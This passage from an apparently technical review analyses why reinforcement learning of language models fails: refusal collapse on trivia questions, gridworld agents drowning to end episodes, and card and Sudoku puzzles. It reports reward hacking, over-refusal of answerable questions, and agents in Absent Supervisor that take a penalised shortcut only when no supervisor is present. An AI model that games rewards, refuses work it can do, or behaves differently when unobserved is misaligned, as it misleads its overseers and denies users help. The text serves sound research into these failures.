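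In the imaginary puzzle with a skill of 2%, the standard deviation of the return is about 25 when the agent quits half the time and 1.5 when it quits 99.9% of the time. If an agent always fails, its return doesn't vary at all. The theorem therefore applies to both penalty avoidance and plain failure to learn, and the gradient alone doesn't show which is happening.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation tasks, using the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied between outputs. The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their outputs scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and how much training changed its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement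 learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, it was 0.72 for both. Most IMDB prompts with little variation already scored well, so neither method had much to change.

To test whether the gradient itself is the problem, rather than the poor exploration that may accompany low variation, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained small networks to spread their predictions over several labels per example, then changed the correct label. For some examples, the new label was one the network had learned to treat as wrong. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with the exact gradient, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$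 for reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of $1/\text{STD}$ for SFT.

On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning with default settings ended with a training reward of 0.101. Razin and colleagues tried to raise it with three higher learning rates, three higher sampling temperatures and three strengths of a bonus for varied output, but all nine runs did worse. SFT before reinforcement learning did help, even on a small fraction of the prompts.

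They considered it unlikely that a language model would become almost deterministic, "barring extreme cases". That is reasonable for long replies, which can be worded in thousands of ways, but a decision to refuse can depend on a single token, and training can quickly make one token almost certain.

### The collapse law

The trivia model that learned to refuse questions it could answer is such a case. Che and colleagues wanted to know why the KL penalty, which is supposed to keep a model near its starting behaviour, had not stopped it. Let $v$ be the logit for answering, so that the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, and let $v_0$ be its value before training. Their central identity gives the gradient of the KL divergence:

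$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathrm{KL} = \sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,(v - v_0).$$

If answering scores $m$ points on average and refusing scores 0, the full gradient for one question is

$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The factor outside the brackets multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. As $v$ falls, the pull back towards $v_0$ grows inside the brackets, but the factor outside shrinks much faster, so the KL penalty is weakest where the model has moved furthest from its starting behaviour.

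The total KL penalty for refusing every question is also small. A model that began by answering 88% of questions and now refuses all of them has a KL divergence of about 2.1 from its starting point, which at $\beta = 0.01$ is a penalty of 0.02 points per question. A bonus for varied output fades in the same way as the KL penalty. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would help, because the penalty for total refusal would then be infinite, but that version is not commonly used.

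This would do no harm to a single question with its own logit. The bracket reaches zero at $v = v_0 + m/\beta$, so the model answers when $m$ is clearly positive and refuses when it is clearly negative. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate logit for each question ends up close to Chow's threshold. But if questions share parameters and the model loses points on most of them, training lowers a component of $v$ that the easy questions also depend on, and the model stops answering those too. In the class of models Che and colleagues analyse, all three of these conditions are necessary for the collapse: refusing is a separate action, answering everything loses points on average, and the questions share a readout of limited range.

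Under these conditions and some further technical ones, they prove that plain policy gradient raises the average reward towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The reward starts below zero, so its curve looks like steady improvement while the model answers fewer and fewer questions. For GRPO, they calculate that the gap shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/t^2$, until the model answers about one time in $G$. The collapse eventually reverses, as in the two-parameter model of quitting, but the delay can be exponentially long.

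In the simulations, a simplified model was given a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer. The trained model, always taking its more likely option, answered none of the questions with any of the three confidence signals. The best policy would have answered 46.9% of them with the most informative signal, and 25.9% and 3.5% with the two weaker ones.

The experiments on real language models used a simpler training method than GRPO. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the collapse. At the end of training on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Che and colleagues measured the gradients on a fixed batch of questions. The reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 in the control run, and the gradient of the KL penalty on answering was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These measurements matter because the proof doesn't strictly cover an ordinary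 transformer, in which answers and refusals share the same weights.

A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, although the model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it knew. Its probability of answering then stayed around 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and by the end its median probability of answering was back at 1.0, with a mean of 0.65. The 1.5-billion-parameter models had not recovered by step 8,000. One run is weak evidence about recovery times, but it shows that the collapse is not always permanent.

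### Reporting confidence instead of refusing

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to refuse during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Once training is over, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold. If the true chance of a correct answer is $k$, the gradient on the reported confidence is $2(k-c)$. This has no factor that vanishes when the model becomes cautious, so a confidence that is too low gets pushed back up.

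The weight $\alpha$ on correct answers has to be greater than 1. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that is right 20% of the time and reports 20% confidence scores 0.84 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence scores a perfect 1. The model could therefore raise its score by getting worse at hard questions and lowering its reported confidence to match.

With $\alpha = 2$, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to 78–81%, depending on the seed, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of questions, and its accuracy was 94%. The confidence came from a small extra layer that took the model's internal state as input, so we don't yet know whether a model could learn to state its confidence in words this way.

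Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, offer some independent support for separating the two jobs. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning with penalties for wrong answers and no supervised warm-up. None of the changes they compared gave a consistent gain, though each run lasted only 252 updates. They also trained a separate selector to decide which of the original model's answers to release, leaving that model unchanged. Compared with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the selector also beat the filter but scored below a system that never answered.

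This kind of fix works only if the designer can remove the agent's way of giving up. That is possible in a trivia task, where the program can require an answer to every question, but not in Island Navigation, where the water is part of the puzzle.

### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept abstaining as an action but changed when it earns a reward. They had seen what they call the "abstention trap" while training two instruct models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has a more than 50% chance of being correct, however hard the training questions are.

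Early in training, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues tried batches of 64, 128 and 256 questions, and accuracy dropped with all three. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. They plot this without stating the step at which it happened, but the whole run was one pass through 19,200 questions, or 300 batches of 64.

To find the cause, they sampled eight replies per question before training and sorted the groups by content. Most of the groups that could provide any training signal about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO reinforces abstaining in such groups, just as it reinforces quitting when every other try fails.

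One of the two systems that Che and colleagues cite as avoiding collapse used this same reward, possibly on data where answering gained points on average. Before training, Llama answered 38.7% of the test questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly, so answering lost points on average, which their theory requires for collapse. Batch size clearly also matters, but their theory doesn't cover it.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, uses the group of eight replies to estimate whether the model can answer a question. If at least one reply is correct, correct replies earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. On its own, this rule still favours abstention early in training, when most groups contain no correct reply. So for the first half of training, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0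 for anything else. Under this reward, a group with no correct reply has no effect on the model, because all its replies earn 0.

| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The differences were larger for Qwen. With the fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1, it abstained on 83.0% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. With KARL, it abstained on 49.5% and got 26.3% right. However, both models gave more wrong answers with KARL than with the fixed reward. KARL also needs hard questions to learn from. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions that it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51.0%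 wrongly.

The mix of rewards in the first half of training was important. Without the simpler reward, Llama's correct answers fell to 36.0%, below where it had started. When all the questions in the first half used the simpler reward, Llama stopped abstaining. The second half then rewarded abstention on questions it couldn't answer, but none of the sampled replies abstained, so Llama never relearned it.

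## Gridworld puzzles: agents that end the episode early

A language model can refuse a question with a single token, but an agent on a grid has to walk to a square that ends the episode. In Island Navigation, water ends the episode, and the nearest water is three moves from the start. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on this puzzle and on three others with different rewards, so their results show both when models learn to end the episode early and when they don't.

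### The text versions of the puzzles

Leike and colleagues gave each puzzle two scores. The agent trains on a visible reward, which Çağatan and Zhao call the observed reward. The agent never receives the second score, a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. In Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, an agent can do well on one score and badly on the other. The two scores are meant to agree in Island Navigation and in Distributional Shift, a puzzle with lava.

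The prompt shows the current grid, the available moves, and the agent's last two observations and moves. Çağatan and Zhao left out the goal partly because the models may have read about these puzzles and could recall answers instead of exploring. The prompt also leaves out the rewards, so the model can learn about them only through the changes training makes to its weights.

They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four and the same settings throughout. Episodes lasted at most 50 moves, half the original limit. They ran the two smaller models with several seeds, the 7-billion-parameter model with three seeds on every puzzle, and the 14-billion-parameter model with three seeds on Island Navigation and Distributional Shift. The 14-billion-parameter model's runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped some time after step 100,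 before the scores had settled, because the computing budget ran out.

Çağatan and Zhao chose instruct models over base models because the instruct models reliably wrote valid moves from the start. Formatting errors, which SFT often fixes, therefore can't explain what went wrong on the island.

### How drowning came out ahead

The code that Leike and colleagues released puts the goal four moves from the start. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 50, so the shortest solution returns 46. Walking straight into the water returns −3, and wandering for all 50 moves returns −50. If every failed attempt used all 50 moves, an agent would have to succeed more than about 49% of the time for trying to reach the goal to have a higher average return than walking into the water.

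Suppose three agents in a group of four drown after three, five and eight moves, and the fourth wanders until time runs out. The mean return is −16.5, and the advantages are +0.70, +0.59, +0.44 and −1.72. GRPO makes all three drownings more likely, the fastest one most of all. Once every agent drowns, if three return −3 and one takes an extra step and returns −4, the slower one gets an advantage of −1.73. Only reaching the goal reverses this, because an agent that solves the puzzle while the other three drown gets +1.73.

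At 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the agents kept heading for the water. Çağatan and Zhao report that at the two smallest sizes the return improved slightly, then levelled off at a poor score. At 14 billion parameters, one of the three seeds learned to walk to the goal and reached a return of about 45, close to the maximum. The behaviour was not stable across seeds, so they don't conclude that scale solves the problem. When one episode in a group reaches the goal and the rest end in drowning, the successful episode gets a large advantage, so a few lucky visits to the goal may have been enough to teach that seed to stop drowning.

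The scores from before training change the picture somewhat. Çağatan and Zhao tested each untrained model on five seeds of ten episodes:

| Average return before training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | −3.18 | −7.56 | −5.80 | −2.10 |
| Distributional Shift | −52.00 | −60.26 | −52.04 | −52.00 |

They describe the untrained models as near the floor on every puzzle. On the island, though, an agent that wanders for 50 moves scores −50, and these models already scored close to −3, the score of an agent that drowns at once. (The 14-billion-parameter model's −2.10 is slightly better than three moves should allow, so the text version may count moves differently.) For three of the four models, the standard deviation of the average scores across seeds was less than 0.4. It would be much larger if the averages near −3 came from a mixture of solutions and long failures.

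So the untrained models almost certainly walked into the water already, and reinforcement learning mostly strengthened that tendency. In the two-parameter model of quitting, these agents began training with a very high quitting rate, where the gradient on skill is tiny.

After inspecting the episodes, Çağatan and Zhao concluded that the models that drowned had mistaken water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. But a model can't learn from how episodes end before it has trained on any, so the misreading probably came from pretraining. GRPO then strengthened it because quick deaths scored well.

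Larger models solved the island without training on it. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters averaged between 43.7 and 46.0, although their prompt did not state the goal either. They saw four past moves instead of two, but the main difference was presumably that they could read the map.

### A puzzle where dying costs 50

Distributional Shift also has tiles that end the episode, but stepping into the lava subtracts 50 from the visible reward. The agent starts two moves from the lava, with the goal beyond it in the same row, so walking straight ahead returns −52. The smallest and largest models scored exactly that before training because, as on the island, they went almost directly to a tile that ends the episode.

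Here, training succeeded at every scale. The return rose steadily, and validation performance closely tracked it. An agent that survives 50 moves without finding the goal gets a return of −50, slightly better than one that walks straight into the lava. In a group with three survivors and one quick death, GRPO gives the episode that ended in death an advantage of −1.73. Training on that signal makes the agent likely to survive long enough to find the goal, which is ten moves away by the route around the lava and gives a return of 40.

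This comparison suggests that the low penalty for drowning mattered, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the maps differ as well as the penalties. It also provides little evidence about whether an agent can cope with a changed map, which is what the puzzle is meant to test. The direct route to the goal has no lava in half of the shifted maps, so a constant score of −52 suggests that the evaluation used the training map. Leike and colleagues' small networks learned that map too, but averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted ones.

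In the released code for the island, entering the water subtracts 50 from the hidden reward but nothing from the visible one, although the two are meant to agree. The scores before training show that the text version also left the penalty out of the visible reward, since otherwise every episode that ended in drowning would have scored below −50. The visible reward still ranks reaching the goal highest, but it greatly understates how serious the designers considered drowning.

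Restoring the penalty wouldn't by itself guarantee that drowning scores worse than wandering. A different implementation, MASA's *Island Navigation*, subtracts 50 from the visible reward when the agent enters the water, so the quickest drowning returns −52. With Çağatan and Zhao's limit of 50 moves, that is slightly worse than wandering. But MASA's default limit is 300 moves, and an agent that wandered for that long would return −300, so drowning would again score better.

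### Puzzles where the reward itself is misspecified

In Boat Race, all four models learned the back-and-forth exploit. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, training raised the visible return from −24 and −35 to about 22, while the hidden return ended near 0.

Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure because the agents never sampled the "globally optimal" policy of completing laps. But that policy is optimal only on the hidden reward. Perfect laps earn no more visible reward than the exploit, so a lack of exploration can't be the main cause. Çağatan and Zhao also suggest that GRPO made the problem worse by scoring whole episodes, but that can't be the main cause either, since scoring each step separately would also favour laps and oscillation equally.

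Absent Supervisor gives the agent a short route to the goal across a punishment tile and a long route around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The tile always costs 30 in the hidden reward, but costs 30 in the visible reward only under supervision. The short route takes three moves and the long one takes nine. Averaged over episodes with and without a supervisor, the possible behaviours compare as follows with the trained models:

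| Behaviour or model | Visible return | Hidden return |
|---|---|---|
| Always crosses the tile | 32 | 17 |
| Crosses only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Never crosses | 41 | 41 |
| 7B after training, two of three seeds | about 25 | about 10 |
| 14B after training | about 40 | about 25 |

The two smallest models ended with a hidden return near zero and a much higher visible one. One seed of the 7-billion-parameter model stalled. Çağatan and Zhao say the gap between the two returns narrowed at 14 billion parameters, but by their approximate figures it was 15 points in both cases. An agent that crosses the tile in every unsupervised episode produces a gap of 15, so the larger model's higher hidden return doesn't show that it behaved better without supervision.

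They also say that the agents never discovered the safe route. That can't be right for the 14-billion-parameter model, because an agent that always crosses the tile can't average more than 32, and this one averaged about 40. It must have taken the long route in many of the supervised episodes and the shortcut in the unsupervised ones. Leike and colleagues' small networks learned the same behaviour. It earns the highest possible visible return, so more exploration would only help an agent find it sooner.

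The agent here lacks information about the hidden penalty. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, supplied some of it without changing any weights. A model played a few episodes, received a warning after each dangerous move, and wrote rules for itself to follow in the next round. On Absent Supervisor, the median hidden return rose from 17 with a fixed prompt to 25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 41 for Gemini 3 Flash. The evidence is thin, with only three seeds, and Gemini also had a median of 41 when it reflected on the visible reward without any warnings.

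On Boat Race, Claude performed worse after reflecting on reward alone. It sailed clockwise under a fixed prompt, but after three rounds of reflection its median hidden return had fallen from 20 to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, although the median visible return also fell, from 10 to −5. The model seems to have drawn the wrong lesson from its rewards.

### Attempts to fix the training

One of the four changes Çağatan and Zhao tried was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual moves. When several episodes in a group pass through the same position, GiGPO compares the results of the moves made from there. With GiGPO, training on Island Navigation and Absent Supervisor ended in the same behaviour as before. On the island, GiGPO can favour a step towards the goal only if some episode in the group goes on to reach it, which never happens if the agents always drown.

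They also rewrote the prompt to encourage exploration, telling the model that gathering information was valuable and asking which parts of the grid it had not visited and whether the obvious move was the best. A second version showed the last ten moves instead of two, so that the agent could notice when it was repeating itself. Both versions increased exploration at first, but the agents still settled on the shortcut in Absent Supervisor once they found it.

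The reported results for the prompts and the longer history come from Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut earns more visible reward. The changes had a better chance of working on the island, where exploration could lead to a return of 46, so their failure on Absent Supervisor is weak evidence that they would also have failed to stop the drowning.

The last change was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities over more tokens. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models converged on the same behaviour as before on every puzzle except Distributional Shift, which they had already learned. With 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their returns fluctuated at large negative values. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation, which seems right, is that varying single tokens changes the wording of the reasoning or an occasional move, while reaching an unfamiliar goal takes several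 consistent moves in a row.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a training method that gets language-model agents to explore more. It rewards an agent for its results over several linked episodes, so that information gathered in one attempt can help in the next. The trained agents' behaviour was more varied than that of agents trained with standard reinforcement learning, and they succeeded more often. Çağatan and Zhao's four changes all kept each episode's score separate, so their results don't rule out this kind of remedy.

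### Does competence prevent exploration?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute all these failures to the models' "initial competence". A language model can already read a grid and move towards something that looks like a target, so it finds a way to score quickly and stops exploring alternatives. If they are right, the failures come from too much prior behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents hack rewards because they start with none.

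A simple calculation for the island puzzle supports part of this. An agent that chose every move at random would reach the goal before the water about one time in five. Its average return would be about −3, no worse than drowning at once, and about 60% of its groups of four would contain at least one solution for GRPO to reinforce. The untrained language models reached the goal much less often than a random agent would. Rainbow, one of the two algorithms that solved the puzzle in 2017, began with only random moves and reduced their share to 1% over 900,000 steps.

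However, a strong prior, right or wrong, describes the cause better than "competence", because the models that drowned had misread the map, while the much more competent ones reached the goal without training. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) studied such priors in a simpler setting, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Language models explored less when the options had meaningful names, which helped if the names matched the rewards and did severe harm if they didn't. The island's tiles also have suggestive labels, with G for the goal and W for water, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test other letters.

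Reinforcement learning can also reduce exploration by itself. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on the same kind of choice problem abandoned the best option early more often than the pretrained model did, even though their overall results improved. Within an episode, they tended to choose the best option either almost always or very rarely. Some of the narrowing that Çağatan and Zhao attribute to the starting model may therefore have developed during reinforcement learning.

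The text study rejects a lack of experience as the cause, but its agents probably trained on far fewer moves than the 2017 networks, which trained for a million. If each of the study's 200 training epochs was one batch of 16 groups, a run contained 12,800 episodes, or about 100,000 moves at most, at three to eight moves per episode. Longer training might have helped more seeds escape this behaviour, though an agent that almost always drowns learns very little from each additional episode.

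Withholding the goal is another possible cause. Çağatan and Zhao tested this on Boat Race by telling the untrained 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-Instruct model to complete laps. Its hidden return rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the reasoning version of Qwen3 reached without being told. They conclude that an unclear task is not the main problem. But a gain of 31 points from one instruction is large, and they did not repeat the test on the island or during reinforcement learning. Telling smaller models that G was the goal might have been enough to stop them from walking into the water.

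The study had no run with SFT on demonstrations, so it shows that reinforcement learning can fail in this way without them, but doesn't test whether they would have helped. The released code includes demonstrations of all four shortest routes across the island, so such a test was possible. Leike and colleagues had suggested learning from demonstrations as one way to explore safely.

If SFT had made a model follow one of those routes even occasionally, some groups would have contained a solution, and GRPO would have reinforced it strongly. Absent Supervisor would be a harder test, because an agent trained to take the long route would earn 41 in an unsupervised episode but could earn 47 by taking the shortcut. Once the agent tried the shortcut, reinforcement learning would begin to undo its training on the demonstrations.

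## Card, number and logic puzzles without demonstrations

On the island, an agent can end the episode early by drowning. Card, number and logic puzzles usually don't allow this, because the episode ends only when the model has answered or used up its attempts. A model that can't solve the puzzle may still be able to raise its return by failing in a way that incurs a smaller penalty.

### Making 24

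In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) introduced GeneralPoints, a card game for language models. The model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card exactly once. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, for example, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 works. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. The reply has to follow a fixed format that lists the cards, their values and the equation. If the equation is wrong, the model gets an error message and can try again, for a total of up to five attempts.

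| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Legal equation that equals 24 | 5 |
| Legal equation that uses each card once but does not equal 24 | −1 |
| Running out of attempts | −1 |
| Equation with numbers that are not on the cards | −2 |
| Any other illegal equation | −3 |

The cheapest way to fail is to write a legal equation that misses 24. Adding up the cards is enough, since 5 + 4 + 10 + 7 = 26 loses only 1 point. Looking for a real solution is riskier for a weak model, because a more complicated equation may turn out to be illegal and lose 3. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds with probability $p$, is illegal with probability $e$, and otherwise loses 1 point. Its expected reward is

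$$5p - 3e - (1 - p - e) = 6p - 2e - 1,$$

which is better than the −1 for adding up the cards only if $p > e/3$. On a single attempt, a model with a 2% chance of success would therefore do better by adding up the cards if more than 6% of its serious attempts were illegal.

Chu and colleagues normally fine-tuned the model on expert answers before reinforcement learning. To test whether this step was necessary, they also applied PPO directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, using a text-only version of the game. None of these runs improved. The model tended to write long, unstructured replies. In one case it began a Python program to search through all combinations of the cards and ran out of space before giving an equation.

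The checking program could not extract an answer from replies like these, which suggests that the model simply failed to learn. Chu and colleagues therefore conclude only that SFT is necessary when the starting model does not follow instructions. They did not test whether a model that follows instructions better would need SFT.

### Reward that rises while success stays flat

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used the same game with the same Llama model and with Qwen-2.5-7B. They report a different failure, which they call reward hacking. When reinforcement learning started from scratch, or from a model with only a little SFT, the training reward rose while the success rate stayed low or flat.

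Their evidence is one reward curve and one success curve. They don't say which puzzle the curves come from, and they print no transcripts, so it isn't clear what the model did to earn the extra reward.

If the puzzle was GeneralPoints, better formatting could explain the whole effect. A model loses 15 points for five illegal equations and 5 points for five legal but wrong ones, so it could gain 10 points without solving any games. Jin and colleagues' records of a separate SFT run show that models can learn the format well before they learn to solve many games. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. At checkpoint 10, 80% of attempts had an illegal format, and the model solved no games. By checkpoint 30, only 1% did, and the model solved 10% of the games within six attempts. Most attempts were still wrong, but under the reward table the model would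 have lost 1 or 2 points for each instead of 3.

A run like this fits the definition of reward hacking, since the measured reward rises while the model fails at the game. But writing legal equations is also a step towards solving the game, so the same curves could come from a model that was making real progress and had not got far enough. A model that had settled on adding up the cards would be a much clearer case of reward hacking. Without transcripts, there is no way to tell which happened.

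Jin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning without SFT hardly converged. They blame the starting model's poor grasp of the task, which produced overwhelmingly low scores and unstable updates. Their explanation is similar to Chu and colleagues', but it doesn't fit well with a steadily rising reward. The two observations may describe different runs, or different stages of one run.

### Too little and too much SFT

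To see how the amount of SFT matters, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on GeneralPoints and started reinforcement learning from many checkpoints, from 0 to 1,600. They tested the models under a changed rule, in which jacks, queens and kings count as 11, 12 and 13. This test measures whether the model can use its arithmetic with card values it was not trained on, but it does not measure reward hacking.

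The model had learned the format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rule peaked at about checkpoint 140 and then declined, although its loss on the original game kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it never raised accuracy above the SFT peak. Qwen peaked at checkpoint 120, and reinforcement learning no longer helped it after about checkpoint 800.

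Jin and colleagues' explanation is that PPO needs a reasonable balance of successes and failures. In the range where reinforcement learning helped, the Llama model solved roughly 40–80% of the games under the original rule. They also tried GRPO with groups of four attempts, and the same reasoning applies. If each attempt either passes or fails, a group provides no signal when all four attempts have the same result. This happens in about 92% of groups at a 2% success rate, 16% at 40%, and 41% at 80%.

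The lower limit of 420 is hard to interpret, however, because at checkpoint 200 the model had only just begun to lose accuracy under the changed rule, so reinforcement learning had little to recover. A run that starts there and brings no improvement is weak evidence that the model needed more SFT. The failures from scratch are better evidence of this, because those models had plenty of room to improve.

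The upper limit fits a result from Chu and colleagues. They trained a model to follow street directions using compass points, then tested it on directions such as left and right. One heavily fine-tuned model got less than 1% of the steps right under the new rule, and reinforcement learning did not fix this. In one example, the prompt allowed only left and right turns, but the model still answered "northwest". Jin and colleagues suggest that too much SFT narrows the policy's choices so much that it hardly explores.

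### Eight puzzles without SFT

Both studies of GeneralPoints depend heavily on one game, whereas *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used eight puzzles. It applied reinforcement learning without task-specific SFT, training a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each puzzle. A reply earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags, and another 0.9 if the answer was correct. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so giving up could never score better than trying.

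| Puzzle | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| List functions: infer a rule that changes one list into another | 19.9% | 71.2% |
| Self-reference: count the consistent ways to assign true and false to seven statements | 13.4% | 64.8% |
| Colour cube: track the faces of a rotating cube | 28.6% | 62.9% |
| Countdown: combine numbers to reach a target | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| Advanced geometry: calculate properties of triangles | 1.5% | 30.9% |
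| ARC 1D: infer a rule that changes a row of coloured cells | 1.8% | 23.4% |
| Zebra puzzles: work out who owns what from a set of clues | 25.4% | 26.5% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Performance improved substantially on six of the eight puzzles without demonstrations. The improvement on Countdown is the most surprising, because the starting model solved only about one problem in 250. That is about four solutions in a batch of 1,000 attempts, which was evidently enough to get training started.

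On Sudoku, the training reward levelled off at 0.1, the reward for correct formatting. The model had learned to put something in the answer tags but never solved a board, and learning stops once every reply earns the same 0.1. In Jin and colleagues' curves, reward also rises while success stays flat, but on Sudoku the source of the extra reward is clear.

A model is very unlikely to solve these boards by chance, as they have 30 to 60 empty cells. If it filled each cell correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a board with 30 empty cells about once in 800 attempts, and one with 60 about once in 650,000. A nearly complete board earns no credit, so the reward can't guide the model towards a solution. The trained model's replies averaged about 450 tokens, while the worked solutions that Cai and colleagues generated with a solver were at least 4,700 tokens long.

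The zebra puzzles need a different explanation, because the model started with many correct answers. Each puzzle asks for a single name, so many of these answers may have been lucky guesses, and reinforcing a lucky guess doesn't teach the model to work through the clues. But guessing can't fully explain the result, since accuracy on the self-reference puzzles rose from 13.4% to 64.8% even though their answers are also short, a single digit.

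### What demonstrations added

Cai and colleagues first tried using the models' own replies as demonstrations. They collected answers from each model trained by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, and then trained that copy by reinforcement learning. This improved results modestly further on most puzzles, but they had no correct examples to use for Sudoku because the model had never produced any.

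They then wrote synthetic solutions for three of the puzzles. Some went straight to the answer, while others contained a set number of mistakes, each followed by a return to an earlier step. The accuracies below are for Sudoku after SFT on these solutions, followed by reinforcement learning.

| Corrected mistakes per solution | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
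| 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Demonstrations made it possible to learn Sudoku, where reinforcement learning alone had failed completely, but they didn't guarantee it. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy across its four runs was 14.4%, zero, 28.9% and zero, a pattern that seems better explained by unstable training than by the number of mistakes in the examples.

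The same model's results on Countdown show that demonstrations can also do harm. It reached 47.9% without SFT but only 38.9% after SFT on flawless solutions. Solutions with one corrected mistake raised the result to 69.7%, while solutions with three lowered it to 32.4%. The model could therefore learn Countdown without SFT, and the effect of SFT on the final result depended on how many corrected mistakes the examples contained. On ARC 1D, by contrast, flawless solutions worked best and took the model from 23.4% to 90.1%.

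Cai and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit comes from formatting. Wrong solutions in the right format often helped almost as much as correct ones, which suggests that format matters a good deal. But reinforcement learning became extremely ineffective when they shuffled their best solutions so that each was paired with the wrong question. On Countdown and ARC 1D, models trained on the shuffled pairs recovered only a negligible reward after 60–80 updates and then stalled. These examples were still well formatted, so good formatting was not enough, and the reasoning also had to refer to the puzzle being solved.

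### The Echo Trap

The Sudoku model never solved a board. The models in *RAGEN* made progress on their puzzles but then lost that progress. They were half-billion-parameter instruct models trained on Sokoban, a version of Frozen Lake with random slips, and a bandit task in which the model makes a single choice between options with uncertain rewards. They had no SFT on the tasks and were penalised 0.1 for a reply in the wrong format.

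On Sokoban and the bandit task, performance improved early and later collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. In the bandit task, the model's replies at first reasoned about the options in varied ways but later repeated the same phrases. *RAGEN* calls this pattern the Echo Trap. Training on the model's own output reinforced wording that happened to earn rewards, until the model produced little else.

In the Echo Trap, the reward itself eventually falls, so it is not reward hacking. But the final reward of a failed run can be misleading, because the trouble may begin before the reward falls. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the rewards of different attempts at the same puzzle became much more alike at step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90, when the gradients also began to spike. On the bandit task, the spread of rewards was lowest around step 70, before the average peaked at step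 120.

The spikes are consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorem, under which rewards that barely vary produce a small expected gradient. The theorem limits only the average update, so a single batch can still produce a large one. Methods that divide by the spread of rewards can also magnify small, accidental differences.

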